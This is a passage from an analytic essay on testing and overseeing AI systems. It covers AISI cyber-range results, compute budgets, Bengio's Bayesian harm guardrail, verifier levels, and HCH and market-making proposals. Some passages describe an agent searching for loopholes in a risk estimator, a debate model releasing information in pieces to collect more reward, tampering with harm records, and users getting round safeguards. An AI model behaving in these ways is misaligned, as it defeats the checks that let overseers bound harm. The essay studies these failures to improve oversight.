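AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026) reported results on a harder range. Zero Energy has stronger security controls than The Last Ones, and its designers did not plant a way in. The table compares complete solves on AISI's ranges. A checkpoint is a saved version of a model.

| Range | Model | Complete solves |
|---|---|---|
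| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, earlier checkpoint | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, earlier checkpoint | none |
| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | none |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

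The Cooling Tower results show how quickly a negative result can go out of date. In April 2026 no model had completed this range, which simulates an attack on industrial control systems. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that the newer checkpoint had completed it. The improvement on The Last Ones is less certain. If both checkpoints had a 45% chance of success per run, their numbers of successes would still differ by three or more about a quarter of the time by chance.

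The jump on Zero Energy from GPT-5.6 Sol to the two Astra models doesn't show whether GPT-5.6 Sol would succeed with a larger compute budget. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, also reports a large difference between models. GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of the hard challenges in the company's test of finding flaws in real software and hardware, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 17%. Neither solved any in the hardest category.

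Both models would have succeeded less often with less compute. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the median successful run cost $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. With a limit of $150 per run, at least six of GPT-6.2 Astra's twelve successful runs would have failed, as would at least six of GPT-6 Astra's eleven. The median was lower for GPT-6.2 Astra because the newer model needed less compute to do the same thing.

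The evaluators disabled the models' cyber safeguards, so the results don't show what the public versions would do. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) also reports that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. In the notation above, these conditions are part of h. The successes prove that the models can compromise this network under these conditions, but we would need a further argument to conclude that they could do it without the head start or against active defenders.

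### Fixed budgets

Evaluators eventually have to stop testing and decide what to do about the model. This is hardest when performance stays flat and then rises as the model uses more tokens, as with The Last Ones, which no model solved completely with fewer than 30 million tokens.

The simplest policy is to fix a budget and report the score. AISI does this to track progress over time, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task. It says the limit makes models comparable and keeps the newest ones from succeeding too often for the test to measure them, but also understates what models can do. With 2.5 million tokens, the best models had an 80% success rate on tasks that take a human expert about 2 hours. AISI estimates that with 50 million tokens they had the same success rate on tasks that take an expert 14 hours.

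A fixed budget is therefore suitable for comparing models but can badly understate the risk from any one of them. METR (2026) recommends reporting a plain score only if extra spending hardly changes it, and otherwise using a measure that accounts for spending.

AISI is trying to define "minimum informative budgets" by checking whether more compute still lets a model complete harder tasks. This can fail if performance stays flat and then rises, because an evaluator who sees no improvement between 5 million and 20 million tokens may stop before the rise at 30 million.

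Irregular proposes looking at the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. This should fall at first as the budget grows, and rise once the extra tokens go mostly to hopeless runs. Evaluators could then choose the budget where it is lowest. But suppose 10 of 100 runs succeed after spending $10 each, and the other 90 would succeed after $60:

- With a limit of $10 per run, the cost per success is $100.
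- With a limit of $50, it is $460, because 90 runs spend five times as much and still fail.
- With a limit of $60, it is $55.

An evaluator who stopped when the cost began to rise would choose the $10 limit and report a 10% success rate for a model that can reach 100%.

Basing the budget on the task as well as the model's curve is safer. AISI found that the fewest tokens any model needed for a task grew roughly in proportion to the human completion time raised to a power between 0.7 and 1. A one-hour task already takes millions of tokens, and a 20-hour task would need 8 to 20 times as many. By this estimate, a failure on The Last Ones at 2.5 million tokens is almost no evidence of inability. However, the relationship varies a lot between tasks and is based only on tasks that some model has solved.

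### Extrapolation

If each doubling of the budget raises the success rate by the same number of percentage points, evaluators can forecast results at large budgets by extending a straight line through results at small ones. AISI illustrates how a low limit can understate a model's ability with the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% of the time with 50 million. That is a gain of about 5.4 points per doubling. An evaluator who had measured this slope on smaller budgets could have forecast the 30% figure without the longer runs.

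The method fails when results stay flat across the budgets tested. Every result for complete solves of The Last Ones below 30 million tokens is zero, so a line fitted to those results forecasts zero at any budget. Counting completed steps helps, because a model completes some steps long before it completes the whole range. But the average number of steps doesn't reliably predict complete solves if many runs get stuck at the same point. As with Jones and colleagues' forecasts of rare failures, the evaluator has to assume that the pattern continues beyond the data. AISI still lists as an open question whether runs with smaller budgets can predict performance at high budgets.

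### Safety margins

Evaluators can also act before a model reaches the level that worries them, for instance by taking precautions at a 5% success rate instead of 30%. This works if the score rises gradually, but on a flat stretch the score is zero, so the model would not reach any threshold above zero.

Evaluators can also test with a larger budget than attackers are likely to have. If the expected budget had been 10 million tokens, testing with 20 million would have missed the complete solves of The Last Ones, but testing with 100 million would have found them. No margin is large enough for every possible curve of performance against budget, and a margin in tokens doesn't cover improvements in tools.

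A developer can also treat a model as capable until it is proven incapable. In August 2026, before releasing Astra, OpenAI wrote that it could not rule out that the model had reached OpenAI's "Critical" level of cyber capability. A model reaches this level if, for example, it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets, given only a general goal. OpenAI scaled up testing of its safeguards without waiting for proof that Astra had reached the level. AISI's December results supported a Critical rating for both Astra models.

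Taken literally, this rule would apply to every model, since no test can rule out a capability entirely. OpenAI applied it because the model's preliminary results were strong. If the model had been on the flat part of its curve, those results would not have provided a warning.

### When the attacker's budget is limited

It is more useful to test whether a model's chance of success within budget B, using a particular setup, is below some acceptable level than to ask whether the model could ever succeed. A language model normally gives every possible token a nonzero probability. With unlimited attempts, even a weak model would therefore eventually produce a working solution by chance, if a short enough one exists, but real attackers have limited money and time.

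This question is decidable in principle for a simulated network, because the model can produce only finitely many responses within B tokens. In practice, evaluators estimate the chance of success by sampling, as they do for rare failures, and enough failed attempts can justify a negative answer at a stated confidence level.

Running enough trials can be expensive. According to The Decoder, a range test of 100 million tokens cost AISI about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, so an attacker with $10,000 could afford about 118 attempts. If that whole series of attempts counts as one trial, an evaluator needs about 60 trials without a success to show with 95% confidence that such an attacker has less than a 5% chance of any success, which would cost around $600,000. Showing that the chance is below 50% takes only five trials, or $50,000. In general, the evaluator must outspend the attacker by a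 factor that depends on how much risk is acceptable.

The verdict also depends on prices. The same test cost about $46 with the open-weight model GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though a cheaper model may be less capable. As prices fall, $10,000 buys more attempts, and a negative verdict stated in dollars can become false even if the model hasn't changed. A limit stated in tokens avoids this problem, but someone must keep checking how many tokens an attacker can afford.

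Better tools can have the same effect. In 2024 AISI listed new tools, fine-tuning, longer context windows and new agent frameworks (the software that lets a model act on its own) among the reasons to retest a model. If a new test reverses the earlier result, a company that runs the model on its own servers can restrict access, but a developer that has published the weights cannot recall them. The developer's original test therefore needs a margin to allow for changes in tools and prices in later years.

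## A harm estimate that improves with compute

A capability test evaluates a whole model, but an oversight procedure can also evaluate each action just before an AI agent takes it. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) describes a guardrail that puts an upper bound on the probability that a proposed action will cause harm, and blocks the action if the bound is too high.

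### The most cautious plausible theory

The probability of harm depends on how the world works, which is uncertain, so the guardrail uses many theories. Each theory assigns probabilities to the observations the system might receive and to harm after each possible action. The guardrail multiplies each theory's prior weight by the probability the theory assigned to the data seen so far, then rescales all the weights to sum to 1. Each rescaled weight is that theory's posterior.

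Suppose an agent asks to restart a server at a power station, and three theories fit the data:

| Theory | Posterior | Probability of harm from a restart |
|---|---|---|
| A: the server is idle | 0.7 | 0.001 |
| B: it produces routine reports | 0.2 | 0.01 |
| C: it controls the cooling | 0.1 | 0.3 |

The average probability of harm, weighted by the posteriors, is about 0.03, but if C is true, the real probability is 0.3. Bengio and colleagues compare averaging to a committee vote, in which the member with the correct theory may be in the minority. Their guardrail uses the most cautious theory that is still plausible. If the guardrail ignores theories with a posterior below 0.05, it keeps C, and its bound on the probability of harm is 0.3.

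In general, with a cut-off of α, the main result is that

P(harm | true theory) ≤ the highest P(harm | theory) among theories with a posterior of at least α.

This holds with probability at least 1 − δ, for any amount of data, provided that α is less than δ times the true theory's prior. (The paper's own rule can keep more theories than this plain cut-off, but the plain cut-off is enough for the proof.)

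If the true theory passes the cut-off, the highest value is at least as high as the true theory's. So we only need to show that the true theory's posterior is unlikely ever to fall below α. Each observation z multiplies the odds of a false theory F against the true theory T by P_F(z)/P_T(z). Since T generates the observations, the average of this factor is the sum of P_T(z) × P_F(z)/P_T(z) over all z, which is at most 1. The odds against the true theory therefore don't grow on average, and neither does the inverse of its posterior. A positive quantity that doesn't grow on average has at most a δ chance of ever reaching 1/δ times its starting value. So with probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory's posterior never falls below δ times its prior.

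Many confidence sequences rely on the same inequality. Like them, the guardrail's bound can be used at any time and doesn't require independent observations.

### What the bound assumes

The guardrail must consider the true theory and give it a non-zero prior. Otherwise, the bound can be too low without any warning. To choose the cut-off α, someone must also know roughly how large that prior is. If A, B and C start with equal priors, a cut-off of 0.05 gives a guarantee of only 85%, and a 95% guarantee needs a cut-off below 0.017.

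The cut-off, α, becomes tiny when there are many theories. If each extra bit of length halves a theory's prior, as in AIXI, a true theory 100 bits long has a prior of about 8 × 10^−31. A 95% guarantee then requires α to be below 4 × 10^−32. Any single theory above the cut-off can block an action by predicting harm.

Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrail on a toy problem in which an agent repeatedly chooses among up to ten actions, and an explosion ends the run if the reward exceeds a threshold. They used 1,024 candidate theories of the rewards, few enough to compute the posterior exactly. With α close to 0, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so explosions were rare but the agent earned little. Explosions became frequent with α close to 1, because the guardrail rejected few actions. At intermediate values, it performed much like a guardrail that averages over the theories. With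 equal priors on the theories, a 95% guarantee requires α below 0.00005, which is at the cautious end of the range.

The experiment also shows that the risk of harm can build up over a run even when the risk of each action is bounded. Even a guardrail given the true theory allowed many deaths when it accepted actions with a harm probability of up to 0.1. Over 25 such actions, the chance of at least one explosion can reach 93%.

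### More data and more compute

The guardrail's answer can improve with more data, because the exact posterior can concentrate on the true theory, and with more computation on the same data, because an estimate of the posterior can approach the exact one.

Bengio and colleagues prove a separate harm bound that is correct in the limit of more data. It assumes independent observations from a fixed distribution, and uses the theory with the highest product of posterior and harm probability. In the server example this is C, with a product of 0.03. Once the true theory has the largest posterior, another theory can have the highest product only if it predicts at least as much harm, so the bound is valid from then on. The proof shows that this eventually happens but doesn't give a sufficient number of observations, so there is no known modulus.

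The main bound holds for any amount of data, so it doesn't need this limit. On this basis, Bengio writes in *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail* that the estimates need "only" asymptotic compute, not asymptotic data, to converge on the true posteriors. More powerful computers could then make AI safer, whereas in most catastrophic scenarios more powerful AI makes things worse.

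More compute can't replace missing data. Even if the server is idle, further computation on the same data still gives a bound of 0.3. Someone has to inspect the server to lower that bound. Some theories also make the same predictions about all the available data. For example, "harm has occurred" and "the system has recorded harm" agree as long as the recording works. Bengio and colleagues suggest that the guardrail keep both theories and treat tampering with the record as a harm in itself.

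### What an unfinished estimate is worth

Exact posteriors usually require too much computation, so Bengio proposes training a neural network to estimate them. He warns that the network will be imperfect and asks how to make sure the agent hasn't learned to find loopholes in the risk estimator.

Suppose a half-trained network gives A, B and C posteriors of 0.77, 0.22 and 0.01. C falls below the cut-off of 0.05, so the bound drops from 0.3 to 0.01. If C is true, the guardrail understates the danger by a factor of 30. The average would fall from about 0.03 to 0.006, a smaller error, because an average changes gradually while the cautious bound jumps when a theory crosses the cut-off. The rule that multiplies posterior by harm would still choose C, but only narrowly, since the product is 0.003 for C and 0.0022 for B.

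A safety margin can restore the bound if someone knows how large the errors are. If every estimated posterior is within e of the exact one, the guardrail can keep all theories with an estimate of at least α − e. In the example, e is 0.09, which is more than α, so the guardrail would have to keep every theory. In the toy problem, where the cut-off is 0.00005, even an error of 0.0001 would have this effect.

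The search for cautious theories has a similar problem. Even if the guardrail can weigh each theory exactly, the most harm predicted by any plausible theory found so far is only a lower limit on the bound it needs. Like Specker's total, this limit can only rise as the search continues, so stopping early can make an action look safer than it is.

A sound version would count all unexamined theories as predicting harm with certainty, much as BEAVER's upper bound on violations includes every unresolved response. But theories with a tiny total prior can have a large total posterior. After 100 coin flips, the theory that the coin is fair gives the exact sequence a probability of about 10^−30. If the unexamined theories have a total prior of 10^−20, one of them might have predicted the sequence perfectly, and they could hold almost all of the posterior. The guardrail would have to examine far more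 theories before the sound bound became useful.

An agent looking for loopholes makes any remaining errors more dangerous. If the estimator wrongly passes one in a thousand harmful actions, an agent that proposes a thousand harmful actions has a 63% chance of getting at least one through, assuming the errors are independent.

### Scientist AI

Bengio's group developed the idea into a design called Scientist AI, which predicts and explains but has no goals of its own. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes that it keep a posterior over theories, favouring simple ones that fit the data, because a system that commits to one explanation can be wrong and overconfident. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, Bengio launched the organisation LawZero in Montreal in June 2025 to build such a system, with $40 million from philanthropic backers.

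*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, July 2026) gives the most detailed account so far. It describes a Predictor that learns from a fixed dataset. The dataset separates facts from claims, so an unverified statement X appears as "this source asserted X". Training rewards the Predictor only for matching the posterior, never for the effects of its answers. A guardrail withholds an answer if the Predictor estimates that releasing it would raise the odds of harm too much. This estimate averages over theories, so the design no longer searches for the most cautious one.

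Bengio and colleagues' case for the Predictor's accuracy assumes that, as training continues, its answers converge on the posterior for all but a vanishing share of the queries it will receive. They prove that, under this assumption, confident answers the posterior doesn't support become vanishingly rare. But they don't prove the convergence or give a rate, and they leave the error from limited compute to future work. They note that after any finite training, the Predictor may still be overconfident on some rare queries. An agent that searches for such queries would make them more common, and the results don't cover adversarial queries.

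There may be no general error bound. In the paper, theories can be computer code of any length, and a posterior over all programs, such as AIXI's, is limit-computable but has no computable modulus of convergence. A suitable finite set of theories avoids this problem, as in the toy experiment, but is more likely to omit the true theory.

Their safety theorem has a different form and doesn't depend on convergence. It calls a Predictor dangerous if using it behind the guardrail would raise the odds of harm, judged by the exact posterior, above a chosen limit. At every step of training,

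P(the Predictor is dangerous) ≤ C × R.

R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors at any level of training error, measured over the random starting points of training. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. The theorem assumes that such a C exists, which makes the proof short. Nobody can compute either number in practice, so the theorem doesn't give the supervisor a figure to act on. Finding many dangerous Predictors would refute the claim that R is small, but failing to find them wouldn't confirm it.

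Bengio and colleagues argue that R is small because serious harm requires many coordinated errors. In their example, a chatbot damages the mental health of 100 users only if the guardrail wrongly approves 100 messages to each of them. If 1% of Predictors made any given error, and the errors were independent, the share making all 10,000 would be 10^−20,000. They stress that the theorem doesn't assume independence, and the errors may well be related. One false belief, such as the belief that cutting off friends is harmless, could cause thousands of them. The argument also excludes harm from isolated honest mistakes due to limited compute, like the half-trained network's misjudgement of the server.

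### Whether this counts as a guarantee

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, rank verifiers from level 0, which gives no quantitative guarantee, to level 10. A verifier here is the part of a safety method that checks an AI system against a specification, using a mathematical model of the world. Bengio is one of the co-authors. The upper levels differ mainly in what a supervisor knows if the verifier stops early:

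| Level | What the verifier provides | What is known after an early stop |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Coverage of every possible input if it runs forever | Not how much remains |
| 7 | The same, but it looks first where failures seem likely | Not how much remains |
| 8 | A formula for how much it has covered at any time | How much remains |
| 9 | A sound bound on the probability of failure, or a proof that it is zero | A true bound, though it may be loose |
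| 10 | The same, with a proof short enough for people to check | The same as level 9 |

Dalrymple and colleagues write that strong guarantees need level 8 or above. A level 8 verifier can run for a finite time and still show how much is left to check. They also argue that testing alone is too weak when people are trying to break a system. They note that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release.

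But their definition of "guaranteed safe AI" is broader and accepts an asymptotic guarantee. They include estimates that converge with more compute mainly for cases where nobody can find a proof or formally define the harm. A system could therefore meet the definition without what they call a strong guarantee.

An asymptotic guarantee describes what a process will achieve with enough resources. It doesn't establish that today's harm estimate of 0.01 is close to the right value, and someone deciding whether to allow the restart needs to know that. Asymptotic guarantees for systems trained by debate have the same limitation. Even level 8 may not be enough on its own. If a verifier has covered 99% of possible states, the remaining 1% may include the ones an attacker will choose. Coverage limits the probability of failure only if it weights states by how likely they are to occur.

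The Bayesian guardrail would be close to level 9 if it could compute its posterior exactly, since its bound would then hold with a stated probability. With a neural network that only converges on the posterior, it is at level 6, or level 7 if the developers also search for its likely failures. Even a level 10 proof is only as good as its model of the world, a weakness that the scale leaves open. The guardrail addresses this by considering many models and basing its decision on the most cautious plausible one.

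### ARIA's change of course

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public research funder, has supported work on such guarantees through its Safeguarded AI programme. David Dalrymple, the programme's first director, originally wanted its machine learning part to produce sound bounds. His revised plan, *Safeguarded AI* (2024), widened the scope to include estimates with "merely asymptotic correctness guarantees" if they used adversarial training, in which developers look for a system's failures and train on them. The wider scope covered levels 7 to 9 but still excluded level 6.

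His reason was that the earlier wording left out approaches the programme wanted to explore, including AI systems that estimate probabilities from a model of the world. This is compatible with requiring level 8 for a strong guarantee, because a method can be worth funding before it is good enough to rely on. Adversarial training may find the most important errors sooner, but it doesn't show how many are left.

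ARIA never funded the main phase of this work. In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (November 2025), ARIA announced that it had stopped choosing a team shortly before applications closed. Dalrymple said that frontier models were improving faster than he had expected and would probably soon have many of the needed abilities anyway. He also thought it more likely than not that ARIA would have selected no applicant.

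Nora Ammann has since become the programme's director, and ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page lists Dalrymple as a technical advisor. In *Safeguarded AI*, the current plan from May 2026, Ammann writes that ARIA has moved the £18 million meant for machine learning to tools for mathematical modelling and formal verification. She adds that timely international agreement on using such gatekeepers has become less likely, so the programme now focuses on making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

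The new tools build on the same idea as proof-carrying code, though a certificate can also be a mathematical object whose existence implies the desired property. ARIA attributed the change to the pace of AI progress and the prospects for international agreement. It did not cite any finding that asymptotic estimates had failed, but the part of the programme that would have tested them no longer exists.

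## Asking what a person would conclude after every argument

The harm estimates in the previous section approach an exactly defined quantity, but many questions about AI systems, such as whether a proposed policy is fair, have no exactly defined answer. Two proposals define the right answer as whatever a person would conclude after an idealised process of thinking. Nobody can finish either process, so a trained model has to approximate the result.

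### Humans consulting HCH

In *Humans Consulting HCH* (2018, first posted in 2016), Paul Christiano imagines a person, Hugh, who answers questions with help from a machine. The machine answers each question exactly as Hugh would if he had the machine himself. Hugh can therefore consult a copy of himself, who can consult further copies, without end. Christiano named this HCH, for "humans consulting HCH", and thought it was the best available way to precisely specify a person's "enlightened judgment".

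Suppose Hugh can add only two numbers at a time and receives a list of eight. He asks the machine for the sum of each half and adds the two replies. Each copy of Hugh does the same with its list of four, and the copies below add pairs. Three levels are enough, and adding more doesn't change the answer.

When questions split into smaller ones like this, we can also sometimes tell that a tree of people has converged on its final answer. If nobody ran out of levels to ask and had to guess, a deeper tree would give the same answer. If someone did, we can't tell in general how many more levels the question needs, or whether any number would be enough.

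Passing a question to a copy doesn't always make it simpler. Suppose Hugh answers "what is 17 × 23?" by asking a copy "what is 23 × 17?", and each copy swaps the numbers again and asks another copy. In a finite tree, if the last copy guesses 400, Hugh answers 400 however deep the tree is, though the right answer is 391. An infinite tree has no last copy, so any number fits the definition. One reader of Christiano's post suggested a worse case, an answer that brainwashes whoever reads it into giving the same answer. Christiano replied that HCH has a whole class of solutions when the chain of questions never ends, and that ruling out the bad ones takes deliberate work.

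Even a modest tree needs a lot of labour. Christiano guessed that a tree with ten levels, in which each person had one day and ten queries, could get from no calculus to roughly general relativity, though he said that most people were less optimistic. That tree contains about 1.1 billion people, so it takes about three million person-years of work.

Christiano therefore also defined a version someone could build, in which a model predicts what a person would say after consulting that same model. Developers could train it in stages. The first model predicts an unaided person, the next predicts a person who can consult the first, and so on. Another reader pointed out that reaching the limit this way would take infinitely many training steps. A trained model also answers without building the tree, so it leaves no record of whether a copy had to guess.

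### Market making

Evan Hubinger (2020), in *AI safety via market making*, proposed another way to estimate where a person's thinking would end. It uses two models. M predicts what the person will believe at the end of the process, and Adv writes arguments. For a yes-or-no question, each training run goes as follows:

1. M reads the arguments so far and predicts the probability that the person will finally give to "yes".
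2. Adv writes the argument that it expects to move M's prediction furthest, in either direction.
3. M reads the new argument and predicts again.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until M's predictions stop changing or the run reaches a set number of rounds.
5. The person reads all the arguments and states a final probability.

Training penalises M for the gap between each prediction and the person's final probability, and rewards Adv for each change in M's prediction. Early in training, a run on the question "is this software update safe to install?" might look like this:

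| Round | Adv's new argument | M's prediction | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None yet | 0.90 | |
| 1 | The update deletes a security log | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| 2 | It first copies the log to another server | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| 3 | The copy leaves out the timestamps | 0.62 | 0.08 |
| 4 | Most timestamps also appear in a backup | 0.64 | 0.02 |
| 5 | The backup runs every night | 0.64 | 0 |

Suppose the person reads the arguments and also settles on 0.64. M's first prediction was 0.26 too high and its second was 0.24 too low. After training on many such runs, M should predict about 0.64 at the start, because it has learned which arguments are coming and how the person will respond to them. Adv then has nothing to gain. The developers discard Adv and keep M, which can answer without any arguments. Hubinger also describes a version in which M predicts a full written answer instead of a probability.

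The name comes from an analogy with prediction markets. If traders can profit by changing the chance of an event, and the price still doesn't move, then the price already allows for everything they could do. In the same way, a prediction that no argument can move already allows for every argument, including those that nobody has made. (A trader in logical induction profits from mispriced sentences but can't change whether they are true.)

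Adv must aim only at the next change in M's prediction. Hubinger warns that if Adv planned ahead, it might release its information in tiny pieces to collect more reward over the whole run. The resulting small changes could also trigger a stopping rule before M's prediction has converged. He proposes using M to help check that neither model is planning ahead.

### Cycles, pauses and persuasive falsehoods

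Suppose the person always gives most weight to the last argument they read. Adv can then alternate between two arguments and make the person's belief switch between 0.3 and 0.7 forever. The belief never converges, so there is no final belief for M to predict.

This may not show in M's predictions. If each training run ends after an unpredictable number of rounds, M does best by predicting about 0.5 every time. Its predictions then look settled, even though the person never holds that value.

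In other cases the process converges later than it appears to. M's prediction might stay at 0.64 for 20 rounds and drop to 0.10 in the next, when Adv finds a serious flaw in the update. A rule that stops after 20 rounds without change would return the wrong answer. Hubinger argues that after convergence no single argument should move the prediction much, because Adv would already have used it. This is true only if Adv can find the best argument.

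It also leaves out arguments that take more than one message. The first half of a decisive argument may change nothing by itself. Adv is rewarded only for the next change in M's predictions, so it isn't rewarded for sending the first half unless M already predicts where the argument leads. Requiring Adv not to plan ahead can therefore keep M's predictions from changing even when an argument exists that would overturn them.

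M may also learn the wrong stopping point. If the person's belief settled within 50 rounds on every training question, a model that predicts their belief at round 50 scores as well as one that predicts their final belief. The two models differ only on questions where the belief takes longer to settle.

Finally, a person's beliefs can settle on a persuasive falsehood. A false claim may have a simple, appealing argument for it and a refutation that the person can't follow. Their belief in the claim might rise from 0.50 to 0.80, 0.93 and 0.95, and stay there. M predicts this limit correctly, but the person is wrong, so more computation only brings M's prediction closer to a mistaken belief.

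Hubinger acknowledges that people may find false arguments more convincing than true ones. To make lying less rewarding, he suggests letting Adv question a copy of itself saved when it made an earlier argument, and inspect that copy's internal workings. If this exposes a lie, M's prediction changes and Adv earns a reward. The method relies on the person understanding how the lie was exposed, so it helps less when a refutation is too difficult to follow.

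### What the ideal versions could solve

In *Alignment proposals and complexity classes*, Hubinger compares alignment proposals by the hardest problems they could solve if training worked perfectly, a measure that researchers first used for debate. He models the person as a program that solves problems in P, the class of problems that some program can solve in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. The person can consult models with unlimited computing power. A proposal "accesses" a class of problems if, for every problem in the class, the person can follow a strategy under which any perfectly trained model gives the right answers. The person need not be able to check those answers.

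Hubinger proved that market making accesses EXP, the problems solvable in a number of steps exponential in some power of the input's length. He first proved a weaker result for HCH, that it accesses PSPACE, which limits memory instead of time. A reader then sketched a proof that HCH also accesses EXP, and Hubinger agreed and updated his list.

The reader's proof uses short questions to cover a very long computation. Suppose a program runs for 2^100 steps, too many for anyone to write out. The question "what symbol is in cell x at step t?" is still short, because x and t have at most 31 digits each. The answer depends only on a few facts about step t − 1, so Hugh asks the machine for those facts, applies one rule and replies. At step 0 he reads the answer from the input. Every chain of questions therefore ends, and only the correct answers are consistent with each other.

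These results are for the original HCH, which people now call weak HCH, according to *Epistemology of HCH*. In strong HCH, people can also send each other pointers, which are short references to texts of any length or to other copies. Ought's *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification* explains that a person can use a pointer to send follow-up messages to a copy they consulted earlier.

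Pointers remove the limit on how much information a question can refer to. Hugh can receive a pointer to the entire memory of a running program, carry out one step, and ask the machine what happens from there. This works for any program known to halt. Strong HCH and market making with pointers therefore both access R, the class of all decidable problems.

In the proof for market making, the person accepts only arguments of the form "one step leads from this state of the program to another, and M predicts a certain answer for that other state." The person can check the last step directly, so M's prediction there must be correct, because otherwise Adv could change it. M's prediction for the step before must then also be correct, and so on back to the start. A real person would have to be just as strict about which arguments to accept.

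Neither proposal solves the halting problem in this way. If a program never halts, Hugh's questions never reach a last step, and M could consistently answer "accept" at every stage. If a program does halt, the tree needs as many levels as the program takes steps. That number is a computable modulus because we can find it by running the program, but anyone who can run the program until it halts doesn't need the tree.

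### The objection that no machine gets there

In the comments on *Alignment proposals and complexity classes*, a reader argued that these results count against the proposals. In this argument, a model is at equilibrium when its training has succeeded perfectly:

1. Nobody can build a physical machine that solves problems outside P.
2. At equilibrium, these proposals would solve problems outside P.
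3. So nobody can build a machine that is at equilibrium.
4. The existing arguments for the safety of these proposals are about the equilibrium.
5. So those arguments don't establish that a machine trained in this way is safe.

The reader noted that the argument depends on PSPACE being larger than P, which is unproved. The later result for weak HCH does not need this assumption, because EXP is known to be larger than P.

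The first premise is too strong. Complexity classes describe how the work grows with the size of the input, and a machine can solve small cases of very hard problems. Another commenter observed that he could solve small logic puzzles from a class believed to be outside P, but couldn't multiply a trillion numbers, although that problem is in P. A machine might therefore match the equilibrium on every question anyone asks it. But the conclusion still holds, because the arguments about the equilibrium don't help a supervisor find out whether the machine matches it.

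Hubinger accepted that arguments about the equilibrium don't necessarily apply to real models, but he didn't think this was necessarily bad news for a proposal, because "it just means you need to find some guarantees that work" away from equilibrium too. He also described the proofs as something like analogies, which help people understand how powerful each proposal is in theory.

The reply fairly describes the missing guarantee but doesn't supply it. Such a guarantee would have to limit how errors build up. Suppose an answer depends on a chain of 1,000 smaller answers, and M has an independent 0.1% chance of making a mistake in each. The whole chain is free of mistakes only 37% of the time, so M can be nearly perfect on single steps and still be unreliable on questions that need many steps.

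### Market making with language models

*From Competition to Coordination* (Gho, Muppavarapu and colleagues, 2025) tested a simplified version of market making on 16 language models. Each model played both roles. As M, it judged a claim with a number between 0 and 1, and as Adv, it argued for the largest possible change in that number. No model was trained and no person took part, so the experiment tests repeated critique more than Hubinger's full proposal. A run ended after ten judgments, or earlier if the last three numbers were within 0.2 of each other.

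They compared the accuracy of the first and last judgments on five sets of questions about facts, common sense and ethics. For the Qwen models, accuracy rose by an average of 6 to 10 percentage points on each set. The GPT and Llama models gained less, and lost about one point on one set of questions about justice. Llama 70B gained 17 points on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, but lost more than a point on each of the two ethics sets. Across all models and question sets, accuracy fell in 22 of 80 cases.

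Gho and colleagues count market making's mathematical stopping rule as an advantage, since debates often end after an arbitrary number of rounds. But the rule's threshold of 0.2 is also arbitrary, and it is loose. The sequence 0.58, 0.50, 0.42 meets it, although the numbers are still falling and the verdict has just changed from "yes" to "no". A cycle between 0.45 and 0.55 also meets it.

A model may also change its answer just because it is asked again, so comparing its last judgment with its first doesn't show what the arguments contributed. Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, measured this with five copies of GPT-4o on 4,900 multiple-choice questions. When the copies disagreed, each one answered again under three separate conditions: seeing nothing from the others, seeing only their answers, and seeing their answers and reasoning.

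When copies thought again without reading the others' reasoning, 37% of answers still changed. Reading that reasoning made individual copies more accurate on the disputed questions (45.9%, compared with 42.2% for thinking again alone), but the majority vote over all the questions was right 77.35% of the time either way. Reading it corrected 107 majority answers, made another 107 wrong, and used 57% more tokens.

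### Whether agreement tracks the truth

Repeated critique usually produces agreement quickly. *MADIAVE* (2025), which had models debate the features of products, reports that they often agreed after one or two rounds. Some debates converged on the right answer, some converged on a wrong one, and in others the answers kept changing. A supervisor without the correct answers can recognise when answers keep changing, but can't tell whether a debate that converged reached the right one.

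Shu (2026), in *Unanimity Without Persuasion*, followed a panel of seven models from different companies as they judged whether pieces of code were correct. Running the code on a full set of tests gave the true answers. The models first voted without seeing each other's views, and then went through three rounds in which each read the others' verdicts and short extracts of their reasoning. On the 291 pieces of code with usable votes in every round, the results were:

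| Round | Unanimous verdicts | Individual votes changed |
|---|---|---|
| Blind vote | 39.5% | |
| 1 | 95.2% | 11.8% |
| 2 | 98.6% | 0.7% |
| 3 | 99.3% | 0.1% |

The panel's votes appeared to settle after one round, which would have convinced anyone waiting for them to stop changing. But accuracy rose only from 91.8% to 92.4%, as the panel misjudged 24 pieces of code at the start and 22 at the end. The vote was split on 16 of the initial errors, while every error at the end was unanimous.

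Losing the split votes matters less in this group than it might seem from those numbers. Most blind votes were split, and split verdicts were wrong 9% of the time, compared with 7% for unanimous ones. Close votes were a better warning of error, since among all 600 pieces of code in the study, the panel misjudged 35% of those with a 4–3 blind vote and 14.5% of the rest. Only ten of the 291 pieces had a 4–3 blind vote, because the models gave unreadable answers more often on disputed code and Shu had to drop those cases. One round reduced the ten close votes to two, and the next left none.

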